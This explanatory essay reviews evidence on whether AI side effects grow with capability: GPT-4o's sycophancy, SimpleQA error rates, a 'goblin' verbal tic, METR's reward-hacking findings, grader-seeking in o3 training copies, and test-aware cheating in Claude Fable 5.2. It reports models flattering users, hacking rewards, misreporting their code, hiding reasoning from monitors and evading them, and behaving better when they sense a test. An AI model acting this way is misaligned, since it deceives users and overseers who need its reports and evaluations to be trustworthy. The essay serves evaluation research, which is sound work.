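In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The following month, OpenAI pointed to a change in its preference training, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had found the new version's behavior slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked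 good and users in a small trial liked it.

Shapira and colleagues conjectured that preference training increases sycophancy more when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with thumbs-up ratings. The episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with outside raters. Still, sycophancy rose sharply between two versions of one model, with no sign that the later one was larger.

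OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by grading answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

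The same kind of training that had made GPT-4o flatter people could therefore also reduce flattery, once the reward penalized it. But a score becomes a weaker measure when it is also the reward, because a model can learn behavior that the grader misses. The trials with real users are better evidence than the fixed test, since their conversations were not chosen to resemble training. However, the card includes no information on who or what judged those answers. If it was a grader like the one in training, the same errors could affect both results.

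A model could also get a low sycophancy score by criticizing everyone. The card's results can't rule this out because it gives no figures for needless criticism or for refusing to accept a valid correction. The closest published evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that Astra, a later model, is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgmental caveats. That counts against a general drift toward scolding, but adding a caveat on a sensitive question is different from reviewing someone's essay too harshly. A good test would have users praise or criticize both strong and weak work when they submit it, and check whether the model's verdict follows the quality of the work.

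Anthropic's reports show that sycophancy can decrease independently of other behavior. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but weaker overall alignment (behaving as developers and users intend) than in larger Claude models. In an automated audit that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5, so the ranking did not simply follow capability.

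Mythos 5.1 also accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorization more often than Mythos 5 did. This resembles the deference to supposed experts that other researchers measured in open models. A test for flattery alone would not detect this behavior.

### Wrong answers and false reports

The GPT-5 card also allows a rare comparison of model sizes within a commercial family, because OpenAI states that the mini and nano versions of its reasoning model are smaller than the main one. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

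| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reasoning model | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-5 reasoning, mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 reasoning, nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The largest GPT-5 model gives the most correct answers, and when it answers, it is the most likely to be right. But it also gives more wrong answers than either smaller version, because it answers almost every question. The problem therefore appears to shrink with size when measured by accuracy but to grow when measured by the number of false statements.

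The change between generations was larger than any difference between sizes. GPT-5 mini and its predecessor o4-mini answer about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 mini gives a third as many wrong answers because it declines to answer about half of the questions. Greater knowledge can't explain that improvement, so a change in training is the likely cause. The main model improved much less, with its share of wrong answers falling from 46% to 40%. The card doesn't explain why the same generation of training made the small model decline to answer so much more often than the large one.

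OpenAI also trained GPT-5's reasoning model to admit when it could not complete a task. It set coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, disabled tools that other tasks required, and left essential parts out of requests, such as the image a question was about. OpenAI rewarded the model for honestly reporting the failure. The first three rows of the table show how often a model gave a deceptive answer when tested in such situations, for example by inventing the contents of a missing image. The last row shows how often it failed to decline a question that had no proper answer.

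| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Unanswerable questions | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks and show by far the largest improvements. The fourth comes from an outside benchmark with a wider range of unanswerable questions. It uses a different measure, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the improvement generalized only partly. The card also doesn't specify what kind of grader gave the reward, so it is unclear whether this training was closer to preference training or to RL on checkable tasks.

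### A verbal habit that spread between models

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. This is the clearest published case of a side effect growing across model generations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language.

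After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI found this in November 2025 while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

A larger increase in mentions of goblins after GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without it. OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with those words, which nobody had intended.

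The training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to other conversations. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Suppose 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers mention a goblin at first. If both rates triple, they reach 3 in 100 and 3 in 10,000. A developer testing a few hundred ordinary conversations would not notice the second increase, but across all of ChatGPT it would mean many more goblin mentions.

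OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass to later models. Developers reuse answers written during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, the next round of fine-tuning trains the model on it directly, and the model then produces more examples of it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

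OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to suppress the words with an instruction in Codex, its coding agent.

This case is closer to preference training than to RL on checkable tasks because the reward was for style, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it was based on human comparisons. OpenAI's explanation doesn't require a link between goblin mentions and capability, because a small reward error and the reuse of data could increase the mentions across generations even if model size stayed constant. A chart of mentions by generation would still look like a fault that worsens with capability. Reusing data also makes it harder to tell which training stage caused a habit. Someone auditing GPT-5.5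 might blame supervised fine-tuning for a habit that began with a reward in an earlier model. Similarly, some open models may have learned sycophancy from the models that wrote their fine-tuning data.

Investigators could trace the word "goblin" because words are easy to count. A tendency to slightly overpraise weak arguments could spread in the same way but would be far harder to find by searching the data.

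### Cheating in METR's tests

The evidence on reward hacking comes mostly from coding agents, so it mostly concerns RL on checkable tasks. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in at least 30% of runs. In one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

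METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different. One model's rate ranged from under 1% to about 30% within a single organization's tests, which is a larger difference than many of those reported between models.

METR's results are evidence against the idea that o3 hacks because it misunderstands what people want, a problem that greater capability should fix. After o3 proposed a plan to hack one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. In another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When told that the work would help scientists with real research, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

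METR notes that its test environments are probably more like the ones where developers train models to get high scores than the ones where they use preferences to teach models to follow instructions. More preference training, in more varied settings, might therefore remove the problem. But METR expects a similar problem wherever a judge gives the reward, because a model can learn to convince the judge instead of serving the user. METR did not test either possibility, since it had no access to OpenAI's training and inferred the source of the problem from the resemblance between environments.

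The hacking rates are probably too low. To check its methods, METR applied two of them to the same runs of an older Claude model. A review of unusually high scores found three cases of hacking, and an AI monitor found four. Only two cases were on both lists, so the review missed two of the five known cases and the monitor missed one. Both may have missed others.

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR was measuring Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

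| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The two larger ones are also far beyond the range of METR's available tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

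The spread makes it hard to plot reward hacking against capability, because cheating changes measured capability. If cheating counts as success, models that cheat more will look more capable, and the plot will show hacking rising with capability even if the two are unrelated. If it counts as failure, those models will look less capable than if they had worked honestly, which biases the plot the other way. For Sol, the choice changes the estimate by a factor of about 24.

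### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also found in its own tests that Sol behaved worse than its predecessor. The company took coding tasks that its employees had given an earlier model and had Sol respond instead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of these tasks, well above the rate for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this to Sol being too eager to finish tasks and reading users' instructions too permissively. The category of objectionable actions is broader than reward hacking and includes sending sensitive data to unapproved services.

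OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as Sol. If Sol's rate was again about 0.25%, this would mean about 135 flagged tasks for Sol and 68 for Astra, a difference too large to be chance. Misbehavior therefore rose with capability in one release and fell in the next.

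Part of the improvement could reflect weaker detection. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from such adversarial tests, and Astra also respected restrictions better in the company's other evaluations. Some real improvement is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI says it changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so nobody can attribute the gain to preference training.

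Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that about half of the environments it used to train models to operate a computer either rewarded some form of hacking or left an opening for it. Checks with earlier models had missed these openings because those models had not found them. This supports the idea that some exploits appear only once a model is capable enough to find them.

Improved environments can also prevent hacking from earning a reward. During training, Anthropic's models attempted to hack at rates between 20% and 28%. Mythos 5.1 was near the lower end of that range, but it earned a reward by hacking only 0.06% of the time. Anthropic had apparently improved its graders faster than the model improved at beating them.

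### How more reinforcement learning changed o3

All of these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead tested copies of one model from different points in a single training run. Continued training doesn't change the number of parameters, so this isolates the effect of more reinforcement learning (RL) better than any comparison between releases. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. It used RL on checkable tasks, so its results apply to preference training only by analogy.

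The researchers wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards. The two usually coincide, so ordinary behavior doesn't show which one a model is following. Stating in the prompt that the grader and the users disagree doesn't reliably show this either, because a capable model may recognize a test and choose the answer that makes it look good. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and sided with the users.

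Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated about 4,600 documents for each claim they wanted the model to believe, including invented news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what an authority preferred but never how an AI model behaved, so that the model would have no example to imitate.

Their first attempts taught a model about only one authority and failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore always set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

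gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when users prefer f),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds instead of percentages keeps the measure from flattening out when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each copy had been trained to please.

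They then measured three harmless choices of coding style in o3, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later copies sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap changed little. If later copies had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents claimed, the gaps between other authorities should have grown too. The strength of the trend varied across the sets of tasks.

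In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
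|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, so sampling error can't explain the change. The late copy also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore hardly changed its behavior, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it greatly. The late copy may have already assumed that finishing was what counted. In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

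Reading what the models wrote would give a weaker picture. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two copies from the o3 run discussed the grader in 30% and 32% of their records and took actions aimed at it in 39% and 42%. These rates show that the behavior is common, but they barely distinguish the two copies and can miss a model that acts on its beliefs without writing them down. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

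Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models because companies are expanding reinforcement learning, more capable models understand their situation better, and a strategy that works across varied tasks has an advantage. They also found that training gpt-oss-120b to hack its tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, so a model that learns to hack in one setting may pick up a more general habit.

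The evidence for this forecast comes from one training run on coding tasks, at one model size. The similar test on the open model Olmo 3 found no effect. The o3 copies had also not been through safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. The researchers count the reward model used in preference training as a kind of grader, and suggest that a chat model might be most sensitive to what its grader rewards in ordinary conversation, but they did not test this. The same method could test it by teaching copies from successive stages of preference training that the reward model favors flattery while users want candor.

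### Low cheating rates at the end of 2026

The newest models cheat less on several tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing a comparison of leading models in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat, and asks whether reward hacking is ending.

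Sampling error can't explain a gap this large, but the gap is weak evidence about scale. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of the developer's methods. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. Both percentages would fit a total of 250 runs per model. If that is the total, Astra's rate comes from two runs, and small differences among the best models are meaningless.

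Low rates can also depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. In half of the comparison, an added sentence in the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheats without the sentence | Cheats with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
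| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than the previous version in both conditions, by 40% without the sentence and by 87% with it. If a model can often detect that it is being tested, ordinary evaluations will exaggerate its progress.

The sentence may have worked for a less troubling reason. It states that behavior matters more than the score, and a model acting on the user's wishes would also respond to that. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and peralice tested only one environment, within a couple of days.

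Across peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In the remaining cases, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions did not match its code, but they were so convincing that peralice at first took the cases for errors by the automated grader. The model also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding task. Anthropic had nearly eliminated the obvious kind of cheating on these tests, but overall Fable 5.2 still lied and overstated its results about as often as Opus 5.5.

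### What developers' figures can establish

Developers can run tests that nobody else can because they have access to real conversations, early copies of their models and records of what the models do inside the company. Their figures are good evidence that a new model behaves better or worse than the last one on a particular test. Their reports aren't purely promotional, since they have also published unfavorable results, such as Sol's higher rate of misbehavior and Astra's greater ability to avoid monitors.

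The choice of test can still favor the newer model. For one set of safety tests, OpenAI deliberately collected conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well. If two equally safe models each failed on 5% of conversations, but on different ones, a test made up only of the older model's failures would give the older model a score of zero and the newer one a nearly perfect score. OpenAI warns that scores on such tests don't represent average use. They also don't fairly measure the difference between generations.

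Outside testers avoid some of these problems but have others. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Judging from this record, side effects may fall once developers target them and persist where nobody measures them. Sycophancy rose in GPT-4o when no launch test covered it, and fell in GPT-5 when OpenAI made a measure of it part of the reward. Mentions of goblins spread through several models before anyone traced their source. GPT-5's honesty improved most on the tests that were most like its training.

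Reward hacking fits this pattern less well. METR publicly described o3's cheating in June 2025, and two months later OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-5 to deceive, cheat and hack less. Yet METR detected its highest rate of cheating so far in an OpenAI model released the following summer. Developers had targeted the problem, but newer models faced new tasks and were better at finding loopholes. A lower rate in one generation therefore does not guarantee a lower rate in the next.

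The other half of the forecast is hard to test because there is no record of the faults that went unmeasured. The GPT-5 card has scores for sycophancy, factual errors and deception, but none for needless length or for giving everyone the same answer. Answers could have become longer or shorter, since most of the open reward models that Fein and colleagues audited had overcorrected for length bias. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their reward models private, so outsiders can't audit those models the same way. But outsiders could give the same questions to every model version still available and compare the length of equally good answers. The same approach would work for diversity and calibration.

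A measured fault may also become harder to detect without becoming rarer. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor can't catch, and recommended fixing the scoring function instead. In 2026, METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

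Tests that developers keep out of training offer a partial answer. When OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), it took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Developers could also test for sycophancy and reward hacking with graders and tasks that they don't use in training. If a fault became less common by the same amount on tests that resemble the training data and on tests that don't, that would be much stronger evidence of a real improvement than a low score on either one.
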